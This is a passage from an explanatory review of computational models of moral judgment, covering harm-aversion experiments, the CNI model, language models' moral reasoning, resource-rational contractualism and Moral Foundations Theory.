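Researchers can estimate a weight of this kind from the trade-offs people make. Crockett, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2014), in *Harm to others outweighs harm to self in moral decision making*, had people choose between money for themselves and pain for themselves or a stranger. Oxford University's *Most people would rather profit by harming themselves instead of others* describes the design. The researchers divided 160 participants into 80 anonymous pairs of a decider and a receiver, and matched the electric shocks to each person's pain threshold. Each decider made 150 to 160 choices in private, such as between 7 shocks for £10 and 10 shocks for £15. The decider always got the money, but the shocks were for the decider in half the choices and for the receiver in the other half. At the end the researchers carried out one of the choices, so any of them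 could have real consequences.

Yu, Siegel and Crockett (2018), in *Modeling Morality in 3‐D*, give the model that best described the choices. The value of the more harmful option, compared with the less harmful one, is

*V* = (1 − *κ*)Δ*m* − *κ*Δ*s*,

where Δ*m* is the extra money, Δ*s* is the number of extra shocks, and *κ* (kappa) is the decider's harm aversion, between 0 and 1. Each decider has one *κ* for shocks to self and another for shocks to the receiver. The probability of choosing the harmful option is

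*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*βV*)),

where a larger *β* means that choices follow *V* more consistently.

In the example above, Δ*m* is 5 and Δ*s* is 3. Suppose *β* is 1. A decider with a *κ* of 0.3 has *V* = 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 3 = 2.6 and takes the extra money with a probability of 93%. With a *κ* of 0.7, *V* is −0.6 and the probability drops to 35%. A decider whose *κ* is 1 gives money no weight and tends to refuse extra shocks however much money is offered, which is the closest the model comes to a strict rule against causing harm. At any lower *κ*, enough money can outweigh the harm.

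On average, deciders gave up 20p per shock to spare themselves and 40p per shock to spare the receiver. They required 30p for each shock added to their own total and 50p for each added to the receiver's. Crockett and colleagues called this pattern "hyperaltruistic" because, in familiar theories of altruism, people value others' welfare at most as highly as their own.

Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015), in *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*, used a version of the model with one more parameter, *λ*, which multiplies losses of money and increases in shocks. It matched 84% of the choices in one study and 85% in the other. In the first, people on a placebo priced a shock to themselves at 35p and a shock to someone else at 44p. If we ignore *λ*, a decider is indifferent when the price of a shock in pounds equals *κ*/(1 − *κ*), so these prices correspond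 to a *κ* of about 0.26 and 0.31. Citalopram, which enhances serotonin, raised the prices to 60p and 73p. Levodopa, which raises dopamine, instead narrowed the gap between the two prices, though this effect was weaker.

The psychological meaning of *κ* is less clear. A high value for shocks to others could mean that their pain matters more to the decider, or that money earned by hurting them matters less. Yu and colleagues report that brain imaging favoured the second explanation. In the more hyperaltruistic deciders, part of the brain's valuation network responded less to money gained by shocking someone else, and no region showed a corresponding difference in its response to pain. Many people would describe this as a rule against profiting from another person's suffering, but the equation represents it as a slightly lower weight on money relative to pain.

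The exchange rate also depends on the setting. Yu and colleagues report that an independent group replicated the hyperaltruistic pattern with a different task, but *Oxytocin restores context-specific hyperaltruistic preference* reports that the pattern disappeared when the choices involved losing money instead of gaining it. Participants in the 2014 experiment could also give some of their winnings to charity, and they gave only 20% on average. So *κ* does not measure a person's general concern for others.

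These are all decisions about what to do, but a model of moral judgment also has to cover judgments of other people. Yu and colleagues describe a second task in which the same participants rated how blameworthy someone else's choices were. Blame rose with the number of extra shocks and fell with the extra profit, so the two quantities had opposite effects here too. But the researchers had to fit a separate regression, with its own weights, to predict the ratings, because they could not derive blame directly from the decision model.

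### Separating consequences, norms and inaction

Trolley problems do not show how much weight a person gives to consequences, because the option that saves more lives always breaks a moral norm. Someone who pushes a man off a footbridge to save five others may care a lot about the five or very little about killing. Saving more lives also always requires action, so a person who refuses may prefer not to get involved. In 2017, Bertram Gawronski and colleagues published the CNI model, named for consequences, norms and inaction, to separate these possibilities.

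The model needs four versions of each dilemma. In an example from *Beyond Trolleyology* (Gawronski and Ng, 2024), a hospital director is treating a foreign student with a rare, contagious virus. In two versions, a medicine would stop the virus from spreading but would kill the student, so a norm forbids giving it to her. In the other two, she will die unless the director takes her out of quarantine and sends her home for treatment, so a norm requires sending her home, but the virus may spread. Within each pair, the virus kills old people and children in one version and causes severe stomach cramps in the other, which determines whether acting does more good than harm.

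The model has three parameters, each between 0 and 1. With probability *C*, the response follows the consequences. If it does not, it follows the norm with probability *N*. If it follows neither, the participant chooses inaction with probability *I* and action with probability 1 − *I*. When the norm forbids the act but the benefits are greater than the costs, as with the medicine and the deadly virus, the probability of acting is therefore

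*P*(act) = *C* + (1 − *C*)(1 − *N*)(1 − *I*).

Suppose *C* is 0.2, *N* is 0.3 and *I* is 0.5. The probability is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.48. The table gives the probability of acting in all four versions for this invented group and two others. The second group cares less about norms (*N* = 0.1) and the third cares more about consequences (*C* = 0.32). Their other values are the same as the first group's.

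| Version | Norm | Better outcome | First group | Weaker norms | Stronger consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, deadly virus | forbids acting | from acting | 48% | 56% | 56% |
| Medicine, cramps | forbids acting | from not acting | 28% | 36% | 24% |
| Sending her home, cramps | requires acting | from acting | 72% | 64% | 76% |
| Sending her home, deadly virus | requires acting | from not acting | 52% | 44% | 44% |

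The second and third groups look identical on the first row, which has the structure of a trolley problem. They differ only on the two middle rows, where the norm and the consequences agree.

Gawronski and Ng combined the CNI studies and found that people who score high on psychopathic traits were much less sensitive to norms (a correlation of −0.45), slightly less sensitive to consequences (−0.15) and somewhat less inclined towards inaction. These people are known to give more utilitarian answers to trolley problems, but the findings suggest that this isn't because they care more about the greater good.

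The CNI studies also bear on Greene's theory. If controlled thought produces utilitarian judgments, people who reflect more should be more sensitive to consequences. They were, but only very slightly (0.08), and they were also more sensitive to norms (0.12). Results this small give little support to the idea that reflection leads people to judge by consequences and intuition leads them to judge by rules. Responses also depended on the wording of the question, with people less sensitive to norms and more inclined towards inaction when asked what they would do than when asked what was acceptable.

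Gawronski and Ng reviewed 67 studies with 16,532 participants and report that the model fitted adequately with few exceptions. That is a fairly weak test, because the model uses three parameters to fit four percentages. Its only exact constraint is that changing the consequences must alter the rate of acting by the same amount whether the norm forbids or requires the act. (In the first group, both differences are 20 points.) Scores for *C* and *N* were stable over a month, with correlations above 0.8, but the correlation for *I* was only 0.41. The model also doesn't describe the mental processes by which people reach their answers, so a high *C* means only that the answers track the consequences.

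In *Consequences, norms, and inaction*, Baron and Goodwin (2020) rejected the model, criticising its assumptions, its dilemmas and the robustness of its results. Their 2021 response to its defenders concentrates on the versions of the dilemmas in which the norm and the consequences favour the same choice. Estimating the model's parameters requires a substantial number of what they call "perverse" responses, such as killing the student to prevent stomach cramps. *More utilitarian judgment in Internet addiction?* reports values of 0.12 for *C*, 0.249 for *N* and 0.451 for *I*. With these values, the model predicts that people will act 36% of the time when both the norm and the consequences count against acting.

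Baron and Goodwin suspect that many of these people read the dilemma differently from the researchers, perhaps disagreeing about which norm applies or which outcome is worse. If so, a trait such as psychopathy may affect how people interpret the dilemmas, and this will appear in the model's results as a difference in their sensitivity to norms or consequences.

They also argue that the order of the two steps could matter, as the invented figures illustrate. If the model checked the norm before the consequences, the first group's percentages would give a *C* of 0.26 and an *N* of 0.24, so consequences would appear to count for slightly more than norms. The group with weaker norms would have a *C* of 0.22 and an *N* of 0.08. The two groups would then differ in both parameters, rather than only in *N* as in the original order. *CAN Algorithm* proposes another tree, in which norms and consequences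 compete in parallel and the stronger one wins. Its four equations are algebraically equivalent to those of the CNI model, so the percentages alone cannot show which tree is right.

Gawronski, Conway and colleagues (2020) replied in *On the validity of the CNI model of moral decision-making*. They defended the model as a way to separate three influences that the traditional dilemmas confuse, and pointed out that its dilemmas come from real events. Gawronski and Ng have since tried to settle which norm is meant. *N* concerns the immediate effect on the person whom the agent could harm or save, and *C* concerns the total effect on everyone. The defence is a convincing argument against going back to trolley problems, which cannot separate the three influences. But a definition only fixes what the researchers mean by a norm. To answer Baron and Goodwin, the researchers would need to ask participants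 which outcome is worse and what the norm requires, and then fit the model to those answers.

### The reasons that language models give

Researchers can ask a language model for its reasons as well as its choice. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) gave more than 50 language models 640 dilemmas in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must kill one of two groups. The groups varied in size and in their members' age, gender, fitness and social status. In one condition the models had to reason step by step before deciding, and in the other they had to decide first and then explain.

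The researchers listed 16 reasons found in about 100 responses and classed each as consequentialist (such as saving the most lives) or deontological (such as treating all lives as equal). Another language model then labelled the reasons in every response. Its labels matched human labels fairly well on a sample, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed and mistaken labels) of 0.82. The researchers used the labels to calculate a score from −1 for wholly deontological reasons to +1 for wholly consequentialist ones, giving more weight to the reasons that the labelling model ranked first.

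The average score was 0.23 for explanations after a decision and 0.05 for reasoning before one. Samway and colleagues describe the reasoning beforehand as mainly deontological, but 0.05 is close to an even balance and slightly on the consequentialist side. The scores are better evidence of a shift between the two conditions than of mainly deontological reasoning. When the groups differed in size, reasoning first also led the language models to save the larger one more often, 79% of the time compared with 64% when they decided first. So they gave relatively more deontological reasons in the condition where they more often saved the larger group.

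The way the researchers sorted the reasons may be part of the explanation. Language models that appealed more often to the equal value of all lives also chose to save the larger group more often, although the researchers classed such appeals as deontological. Samway and colleagues acknowledge that some reasons could be classed either way. For example, protecting the vulnerable can be a duty or a way to reduce total harm. The models' reasons were also more deontological when the groups were the same size, where counting lives cannot settle the choice, and more consequentialist when the sizes differed. This difference was larger in more capable models, as measured by a general knowledge test.

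Six language models trained to deliberate before answering mostly gave more consequentialist reasons than similar models without that training. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

A language model's stated reasons are also uncertain evidence of how it reached its decision, since earlier studies found that the answer does not always depend on the reasoning written before it. Samway and colleagues found that reasons given before a decision predicted it better than explanations given afterwards. They take this to suggest that the reasons given beforehand are more faithful, but note that it does not establish causation.

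*Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* offers a partial parallel in people. It used the CNI model and found that people who thought about their reasons before choosing became more sensitive to norms. The comparison is loose because that result comes from people's choices, while Samway and colleagues' score comes from the words a language model produced. The car dilemmas also have no option of doing nothing and no norm that favours one side throughout. A closer comparison would give language models all four versions of the CNI dilemmas and analyse their choices.

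### Where the labels come from

Each of these models requires someone to first describe the situation in the model's terms. In Crockett and colleagues' experiments, the screen displayed the number of shocks and the amount of money, so Δ*s* and Δ*m* required no interpretation. Few moral problems come with such quantities already specified. The hospital director knows only that taking the student out of quarantine carries a "considerable risk" of spreading the virus, and has to judge how many people might die and how likely that is. The CNI model does not include this estimate. Its designers decided in advance which outcome was better, and Baron and Goodwin's criticism is largely that some participants may have disagreed.

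Model-free learning has a similar gap in how it defines actions. The update rule changes the value of "hitting" after a scolding, but someone must first decide which movements count as hitting. If the stored action is "cutting a person with a knife", a surgeon's incision gets the same bad value as a stabbing. Narrower categories can separate the two, but then what the learner knows about one kind of cutting no longer carries over to others. An act tree could supply suitable categories, but only if something else had already built the tree from the text.

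The CNI model also takes the norms as given. Its parameter *N* is the probability that a response follows a norm when the consequences have not already determined the response. *N* falls by the same amount whether a person ignores a norm or thinks the case is a legitimate exception to it, so the model cannot represent the judgment that a rule is good but does not apply in a particular case.

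## Can one theory of agreement explain when rules give way?

Most people think it is wrong to take a colleague's food without asking, but they may still think it is fine to take a granola bar from her desk if they are sure she would say yes. The CNI model cannot distinguish this kind of exception from indifference to the rule. In *Resource-rational contractualism*, Levine, Chater and colleagues (2024) propose a theory of where moral rules come from and when people set them aside.

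According to the theory, the ideal moral judgment is the one that everyone affected would agree to if they could negotiate. People rarely have the time or information for that, so they use less demanding methods that usually come close to the same answer. A method is resource-rational if it makes the best use of limited time, information and computation. On this view, following rules and weighing outcomes are two ways of estimating what people would agree to. Kanwal and colleagues' *Bounded Morality* also treats ethical theories as shortcuts, but for approximating a sum of welfare.

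### What the parties would agree to

To make "would agree to" precise, Levine and colleagues use a formula that the mathematician John Nash published in 1950. Suppose two people will get *d*₁ and *d*₂ if they fail to reach a deal. Nash's solution is the deal whose values to them, *u*₁ and *u*₂, make the product

(*u*₁ − *d*₁) × (*u*₂ − *d*₂)

as large as possible. Each bracket is what one person gains from the deal.

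In their example, two people, here called Ann and Bea, have to divide ten tokens, each worth $1 to Ann and $2 to Bea. Both get nothing without a deal. Giving every token to Bea produces the largest total, $20, but Ann has no reason to accept. If Ann gets *x* tokens, the product of their gains is *x* × 2(10 − *x*), which is largest when *x* is 5. Ann then gets $5 and Bea gets $10. The total is only $15, but both are better off than without a deal, and most people would probably find the split fairer. It makes no difference that Bea values each token twice as much, because this doubles the product for every split. Unlike adding up welfare, the formula therefore needs no common scale for comparing one person's welfare with another's.

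Now suppose that Ann would have $4 if the talks failed. The product becomes (*x* − 4) × 2(10 − *x*), which is largest when Ann gets 7 tokens. She does better because she has less to lose if the talks fail.

Experiments have found that people who work together to divide resources arrive at splits close to Nash's solution and consider them fair. But this solution favours whoever has the stronger bargaining position. A worker with no better option may accept very low pay in very poor conditions, and both sides are better off than without a deal. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that many people still think this is wrong, and that contractualist theories often treat equal rights as outside their scope. Roberts-Gaal, Le Pargneux and Cushman, in *How the logic of bargaining shapes moral judgments about resource divisions*, suggest that a key difference is whether the logic of bargaining drives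 the interaction. If so, a model has to classify the interaction before it can apply Nash's solution.

### Cheaper ways to the same answer

People can save effort by imagining a negotiation or by reusing the result of an earlier one. They can also agree on terms that cover many cases. The table combines these options.

| What the agreement covers | Negotiate | Imagine the negotiation | Reuse an earlier agreement |
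|---|---|---|---|
| This case only | talk it over | virtual bargaining | follow a precedent |
| How much each person's welfare counts | argue over who deserves more consideration | ask whether the other person would feel valued enough | weigh costs and benefits with the settled weights |
| Which acts are allowed | agree on a rule | universalization | follow the rule |

Following a rule takes the least effort of any method, because it doesn't require predicting what others would accept or how the act will affect them. But a rule only saves effort if it has the right scope. "Don't do anything" covers every case and is often wrong. A rule against stealing from a woman in a floral dress at a particular café on May 7 is always right but will probably never apply again.

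Agreed weights explain why the same person's welfare can count for more in one situation than in another, which is hard to explain with ordinary consequentialism. A kindergarten teacher gives his pupils' welfare a lot of weight at work and much less when he visits his parents over the holidays. This makes sense if the weights come from an agreement about his job, but not if each child's welfare should count equally in every situation.

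### What if everyone felt free to do that?

In *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020) studied how people use the question "What if everybody did that?" Taken literally, the question implies that becoming a dentist is wrong, because society would collapse if everyone did it. The researchers therefore ask what would happen if everyone *felt free* to do it. Under this version, becoming a dentist is acceptable, because everyone already feels free to do it and most people don't want to.

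Their main test is a "threshold problem", in which an act harms nobody if a few people do it but harms everyone if many do. Twenty people are fishing on holiday when a powerful new hook becomes available. Nothing bad will happen if fewer than three people use it, but the fish will die out if more than seven do. John wants to use the hook. In one version, nobody else is interested. In the other, everyone else would like to use it but has decided not to because they are worried about the fish. In both versions, John knows he will be the only one using it, so his act will do no harm.

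Among 608 participants, who read this story or one like it, 76% found the act acceptable when nobody else was interested and 44% when everyone was. A model that looks only at actual consequences predicts no difference. The universalization model is

*P*(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + exp(*τ*[*U*(0) − *U*(*n*ᵢ)] + *β*)),

where *U*(*n*) is the total utility when *n* people act, *n*ᵢ is the number who would act if they felt free to, *τ* is the weight on the difference in utility, and *β* is a general leaning towards disapproval (or approval, if it is negative). Suppose that losing the fish costs 10 units of utility, *τ* is 0.14 and *β* is −1.15. The formula then gives 76% when nobody else is interested and 44% when everyone is. These values are invented to match the data, which is easy with two free parameters and two percentages, so the match is no evidence for the model.

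Better evidence comes from experiments that changed the threshold. In one, all 20 people were interested in the hook but would not use it, because they were committed to traditional fishing. They knew nothing of any danger to the fish. John's act was accepted by 51% of participants when more than five users would have destroyed the fish population, and by 93% when no number of users would have. If participants were simply adopting the other fishermen's norm, the two figures should have been the same. In another experiment, approval fell fastest when the number of interested people passed the threshold, wherever the researchers had set it.

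They also tested whose utility matters. In a variant, John runs a tour boat and wants to use a new motor oil that would kill the fish if many people used it. Losing the fish would not hurt his business, but participants still found it less acceptable for him to use the oil when the fishermen were interested in it too (42% accepted it) than when they were not (71%). This counts against a Kantian version of the idea, in which an act is wrong if everyone doing it would defeat the agent's own purpose.

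Most participants, however, did not universalize. When they judged several versions of the hook story with different numbers of interested people, 55% accepted John's act every time and 18% rejected it every time. The other 27% changed their answers as the model predicts. The smooth curve for the whole group is therefore an average that includes many people whose judgments never changed. Levine and colleagues do not claim that universalization is the only or the dominant method.

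Universalizing is also only loosely linked to agreement. *Contractualist Moral Cognition*, a review of this research, likens universalizing to working out what everyone in a community could agree to. But *U* in the formula is total utility, and nothing in the formula represents a bargain. A rule utilitarian, who favours whichever rules produce the most welfare, would ask the same question and get the same answer.

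### The neighbour's blue house

Virtual bargaining means imagining what particular people would agree to. Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *When rules are over-ruled*, tested it with a story that was probably unlike anything participants had judged before. A rich stranger offers Hank money to do something to his neighbour's property, ranging from painting the mailbox blue to demolishing the house. The offer is between $100 and $1 million, except in one condition where the stranger threatens to kill Hank's son. A separate group of 100 people stated the lowest payment they would accept for the same things to be done to their own property.

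Suppose the stranger offers $10,000 and the neighbour would want at least $2,000. Both men can gain from a deal, so the act should be acceptable if Hank pays. If he pays *p*, the product of the two gains is (10,000 − *p*) × (*p* − 2,000), which is largest when *p* is $6,000. Levine and colleagues predict, less exactly, that some participants will say Hank owes only enough to cover the damage and others will say he owes half the offer, and they found both answers. For an offer of $1 million, Nash's formula would give the neighbour $501,000, which is hard to tell apart from half. The large offers therefore provide little evidence that people compute anything like Nash's solution.

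Hank does not know his neighbour's price. A simple probabilistic version of the model would set the probability of agreement equal to the proportion of neighbours whose price is no higher than the payment. Levine and colleagues instead used a single cautious estimate, the price that 90% of people would accept. In a regression on the log odds of acceptance, the coefficient was 0.136 for the logarithm of the offer and −0.212 for the logarithm of this price. Acceptance rose with the offer and fell with the price, as the model predicts. But because the price coefficient is larger in size, multiplying both amounts by ten lowers predicted acceptance, which would not happen if only the ratio of offer to price mattered. Perhaps people object to serious damage even when the money would cover it. Trujillo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Resource‐Rational Virtual Bargaining for Moral Judgment*, have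 since worked towards a probabilistic cognitive model of virtual bargaining.

About 60% of participants judged every case they saw unacceptable. They seem to have followed a strict rule against interfering with other people's property.

A second experiment tested why Hank would owe the money. He could earn $1 million by painting the house of a stranger, Steve. He had also read about another stranger, Carol, whose house someone had painted by mistake. Of the 163 participants, 42% said Hank should accept and give some of the money to Steve alone, and another 42% said he should refuse. Nobody said he should give some to Carol alone, and fewer than 2% said he should accept and give the money to charity, which would probably do the most good. This is strong evidence that participants weren't trying to maximise welfare. It doesn't show that they imagined a bargain, because a simple rule that people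 should pay for the damage they do would also favour Steve over Carol.

The third experiment addresses that alternative. Some participants learned that the neighbour was reasonable and would probably agree to have his house painted, and others that he was unreasonable and would probably refuse. The damage was the same in both cases, so a rule about paying for damage predicts no difference. Participants were more likely to say that Hank should accept and share the money when the neighbour was reasonable. The result was marginal in a first sample of 145 people and clear in a second of 582. However, participants already knew what the neighbour would probably decide, so they could take his wishes into account without simulating a negotiation. The experiment therefore supports hypothetical consent more than it supports bargaining.

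### When the extra effort is worth it

Rules lose their advantage if people check each rule by imagining a negotiation. Levine and colleagues describe deciding when to check as a strategy selection problem with no straightforward solution. *Resource-rational contractualism* predicts that people will put more effort into reasoning when a situation is unusual, when the stakes are high, or when they suspect they would personally gain from a new deal.

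Invented numbers can illustrate the trade-off. Suppose a rule gives the right answer 90% of the time and takes no effort to apply, while an imagined negotiation is right 98% of the time and takes 1 unit of effort. If a right answer is worth *s* units, negotiating is better when 0.98*s* − 1 > 0.90*s*, which is true when *s* is above 12.5. Below that value, a sensible person follows the rule and accepts some mistakes. To predict an actual judgment this way, a researcher would need to measure how accurate each method is and how much effort it takes, because the theory does not specify these numbers.

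Wu, Ren and colleagues (2023) tested the prediction about stakes in two moral dilemmas. The higher the stakes, the more people used an effortful method instead of following a general rule. The evidence for language models was mixed, and the models tested are now several years old. Even a clear shift in a language model would be hard to interpret, because the model could have learned the pattern from human writing without effort affecting its choice.

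Another way to decide when a rule should give way is to consider its purpose. People generally accept that a customer who got the wrong coffee may go back to the front of the line, but not that a customer in a hurry may go there, though both would benefit from skipping the wait. Levine and colleagues argue that the rule exists to share out waiting and coffee fairly. The customer with the wrong drink has already waited, while the one in a hurry wants coffee without waiting. Universalization gives the same answer, because many customers are in a hurry and few get the wrong drink. Awad, Levine and colleagues have studied when people find it acceptable to cut in line. The 2024 paper on virtual bargaining cites their work as part of the growing evidence that people universalize to decide whether to break a rule. Researchers have also used rule-breaking cases to build a dataset for language models.

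People often have to work out a rule's purpose. Suppose a traveller arrives in a village where anyone may take water freely from a nearby well but only one bucket a week from a distant one. People who are pregnant or sick may take a bucket a day from the distant well. The traveller can infer that its water is scarce and probably cleaner. This reasoning uses the model of agreement in reverse, inferring from the rule the needs that would have led people to adopt it, much as an observer infers intentions from an action. Levine and colleagues leave testing this kind of inference to future work.

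### How other researchers responded

In June 2026, the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published 27 commentaries on the theory, which provide unusually direct evidence of whether other specialists accept it. Several commentators propose extensions, while others reject central parts of the theory. Some agree that moral judgment is contractualist but deny that people simulate bargaining.

Lieder, Cheung and Maier argue in *What is Morality for?* that contractualism may not be the only theory that can unify the different methods of moral judgment. Other moral aims, alone or together, could be combined with resource-rationality in the same way. For example, someone who thinks morality aims at the greatest welfare can also explain rules as approximations that take less effort to apply. This objection seems right, because evidence that people save effort does not show which ideal they are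 approximating. Only cases in which the ideals conflict can show that. The blue-house experiments include such cases, but the many participants who refused every offer could have been following a rule that approximates either ideal.

In *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism*, Lloyd argues that Levine and colleagues understate the range of judgments their theory cannot easily explain, including judgments about animals and people not yet born, who cannot negotiate. In the original article, Levine and colleagues already exclude parents' duties to their children and the condemnation of acts without victims, such as eating certain foods. They suggest that concern for distant strangers may come from applying existing agreements too widely, or from a wish for a good reputation. Both explanations could also apply to concern for animals, but that concern would then not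 come from a bargain. Lloyd adds that Levine and colleagues overstate how much the rival theories fail to explain.

*The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism* (2026) questions the theory's ordering of the methods. It argues that computational capacity alone does not determine which method people use, and cites the persistence and influence of model-free decisions.

Chandra and Kleiman-Weiner want the theory to specify how the mind represents a contract. They suggest something like a computer program whose terms can include uncertainty, such as "it is okay if I am confident that this is what you want". A program with rigid terms would fail in situations nobody foresaw. With an explicit representation, researchers could predict when people will replace a list of special cases with a general rule. Even Kleiman-Weiner, who helped run both the universalization and the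 blue-house experiments, regards this part of the theory as unfinished.

Another commentary raises the question of falsifiability, and trolley problems show why this is a concern. Six people who do not yet know which of them will be on the footbridge would all agree that a bystander should push the man, because each has a 1 in 6 chance of dying if he is pushed and a 5 in 6 chance if he is not. Once they know their places, the man on the bridge would refuse, but so would the man on the side track in the switch case. Agreement before people know their places permits both acts, and agreement afterwards forbids both, so neither produces the usual pattern of judgments. A defender can add a stored rule against pushing people, but must then explain why people would agree to that rule and not to one against diverting trolleys.

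The participants who rejected every offer to Hank raise a similar difficulty. Levine and colleagues suggest that some of them may have been bargaining but gave extra weight to keeping rules or assumed that the neighbour would be outraged. If researchers can add such assumptions after seeing the answers, both acceptance and refusal will fit the theory. Levine and colleagues do describe a fair test, in which researchers tell these participants that the neighbour would gladly accept the damage for suitable compensation. Strict rule-followers should still refuse, while people who had imagined an angry neighbour should change their minds.

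In *Agreements and disagreements with resource-rational contractualism*, Levine, Chater and colleagues reply to commentaries on their theory and use them to revise their original ideas. They write that the commentaries help to advance the theory and clarify its limitations. They discuss computational work and the choice between methods as possible extensions. The challenges and limits they discuss include those who cannot bargain, the consequentialist critique, and whether the theory is really one theory or three.

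The reply also covers wider applications, including AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act according to human values. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) had already proposed that AI systems should approximate the agreements that rational parties would form, since getting real agreement from everyone affected takes a lot of time and resources. This proposal is normative, so it could be good policy even if people do not make their own moral judgments this way.

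## Can moral foundations serve as parts of a model?

Moral Foundations Theory includes the condemnation of victimless acts, which Levine and colleagues' theory of agreement leaves out. The psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph searched anthropological and evolutionary research for concerns that recur in moral codes around the world. In 2004 they proposed all the foundations on Liu and colleagues' list except liberty, which Haidt later suggested as a sixth.

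A modeller could treat each foundation as a variable, score a case on all of them and calculate a verdict from the scores. This would require the right list of foundations, a way to score cases and a formula for combining the scores.

### What the theory claims

Graham, Haidt and colleagues (2013), in *Moral Foundations Theory*, summarise the theory in four claims, and write that psychologists would have to abandon it if any of them proved false. One claim is that the moral mind has an innate first draft, meaning one organised before experience but open to later change. In an experiment they cite, young rhesus monkeys with no fear of snakes learned to fear a plastic snake after watching a video just once of an adult reacting fearfully to it. Seeing an adult react fearfully to plastic flowers had no such effect. Graham and colleagues think children are similarly prepared to learn some moral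 attitudes, such as wanting revenge, more easily than others, such as loving their enemies. This claim is weaker than Mikhail's, because people could be born ready to learn certain rules without being born with the rules.

Culture then shapes how these innate foundations develop. Haidt and Joseph compared the foundations to taste receptors, which are the same everywhere even though cuisines differ enormously. Researchers found, for example, that Brahmins in India thought it immoral for a son to eat meat or cut his hair in the ten days after his father's death.

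Graham and colleagues also claim that people judge by quick intuition and reason afterwards, and that there are several foundations because our ancestors faced several recurring social problems. They do not insist on a particular number of foundations, and they expected their list to change.

The table pairs each foundation with an example from the Moral Foundations Vignettes, a set of short scenarios that Scott Clifford and colleagues published in 2015. Its descriptions of the problems behind the first five foundations follow *A Survey on Moral Foundation Theory and Pre-Trained Language Models* (Zangari, Greco and colleagues, 2024).

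| Foundation | Problem it may have evolved to solve | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Care | protecting children | a boy laughs at an amputee on the subway |
| Fairness | gaining from two-way partnerships | a student copies a classmate's exam answers |
| Loyalty | forming cohesive groups | an employee jokes with competitors about his company's bad year |
| Authority | forming useful relationships within hierarchies | a girl ignores her father's orders and takes the car after curfew |
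| Sanctity (or purity) | avoiding infectious disease | a man has sex with a frozen chicken before cooking it for dinner |
| Liberty | resisting domination | a man tells his fiancée she has to switch to his political party |

Moral foundations theorists call care and fairness "individualizing" because they protect individuals, and loyalty, authority and sanctity "binding" because they hold groups together. In the United States, liberals score slightly higher than conservatives on the individualizing foundations, and conservatives tend to score higher on the binding ones.

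### Measuring what people care about

The original Moral Foundations Questionnaire, published in 2011, has 30 items in two parts. In one part, people rate how relevant various considerations are when they decide whether something is wrong, such as whether some people were treated differently from others. In the other, they agree or disagree with moral statements, such as that people should not do disgusting things even if no one is harmed.

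Critics objected that fairness can mean equality, where people get the same, or proportionality, where they get what they have earned. If a manager splits a bonus equally between a hard worker and a lazy one, someone who cares about equality will approve and someone who cares about proportionality will not. A model with a single fairness variable cannot represent this difference. Skurka, Jarman-Miller and colleagues (2019), in *All Things Being Equal*, surveyed two national samples of 1,499 American adults and found that proportionality and a separate concern they called equity were distinct from the original foundations.

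*Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) replaced fairness with two foundations, equality and proportionality. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic.) Its questionnaire has 36 statements, selected from an initial 116, with six for each foundation. Respondents rate how well each statement describes them. One equality statement is that society would have fewer problems if people had the same income, and one proportionality statement is that hard-working people should end up with more money. Liberty is not among the six foundations.

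Across 19 countries, the average correlation between equality and proportionality was only 0.21. It ranged from 0.47 in the United Arab Emirates to −0.04 in Belgium, where how much people cared about equality was almost unrelated to how much they cared about merit. This is good evidence that the old fairness score mixed two concerns.

### Do the same foundations appear everywhere?

Researchers test the list with factor analysis, which looks for groups of items that people tend to answer alike. If the five foundations are real, people should answer the items within each foundation, such as care, alike. With the original questionnaire, five factors usually fitted the answers better than one or two. Zangari and colleagues report this result for Sweden, for example. But Atari and colleagues note that in all these studies the fit was well below the usual standards. In the United Kingdom, other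 researchers could not reproduce the five factors and suggested two, compassion and traditionalism.

Comparisons between countries also require measurement invariance, which means that people with the same level of concern get similar scores in each country. If a translated item about purity sounds more extreme in one language, people in two countries may score differently even though they care equally about purity. Published tests of invariance conflict. Doğruyol and colleagues (2019), in *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable*, analysed data from 30 societies and concluded that the results supported at least five kinds of moral concern, although the questionnaire items were related to those concerns differently in WEIRD and non-WEIRD cultures. A study of 27 countries by other researchers found that a short form of the questionnaire was not invariant enough to compare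 those countries. Atari and colleagues add that sorting societies into only two groups, as Doğruyol and colleagues did, is a crude way to test for cultural differences.

The revised questionnaire does better. Scores for every foundation except purity passed the test for comparability across the 19 countries, which had 3,902 participants in total. The test allows at most 25% of an item set's parameters to differ between countries. For purity, 39.5% of one type differed, while loyalty passed narrowly with 24.6%. When Atari and colleagues fitted the same six factors in every country, they got a comparative fit index of 0.896, just below the common minimum of 0.90 (1 is a perfect fit). A more flexible analysis gave 0.979, but they had used the same data to discard 14 poorly performing items, which makes a good fit easier to get.

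Some of the remaining items do not fit their foundation well either. The statement that a sports team's strength comes from its members' loyalty to each other was more closely related to the authority factor (0.36) than to loyalty (0.10). The statement that the human body is like a temple was more closely related to authority (0.37) than to purity (0.21).

Factor analysis has a more basic limitation for modelling. It finds the dimensions on which people differ, which may not be the steps by which any one person reaches a judgment. If everyone valued care to the same degree, factor analysis would find no care factor, even if every judgment depended on care.

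### Two rival accounts

The psychologists Kurt Gray and Chelsea Schein think that people make moral judgments by comparing acts with one mental template, in which an agent intentionally harms a vulnerable patient. The closer the match, the more immoral the act seems. In this theory, called dyadic morality, disloyalty and impurity are varieties of perceived harm, and people disagree about morality mostly because they disagree about who is vulnerable and what harms them.

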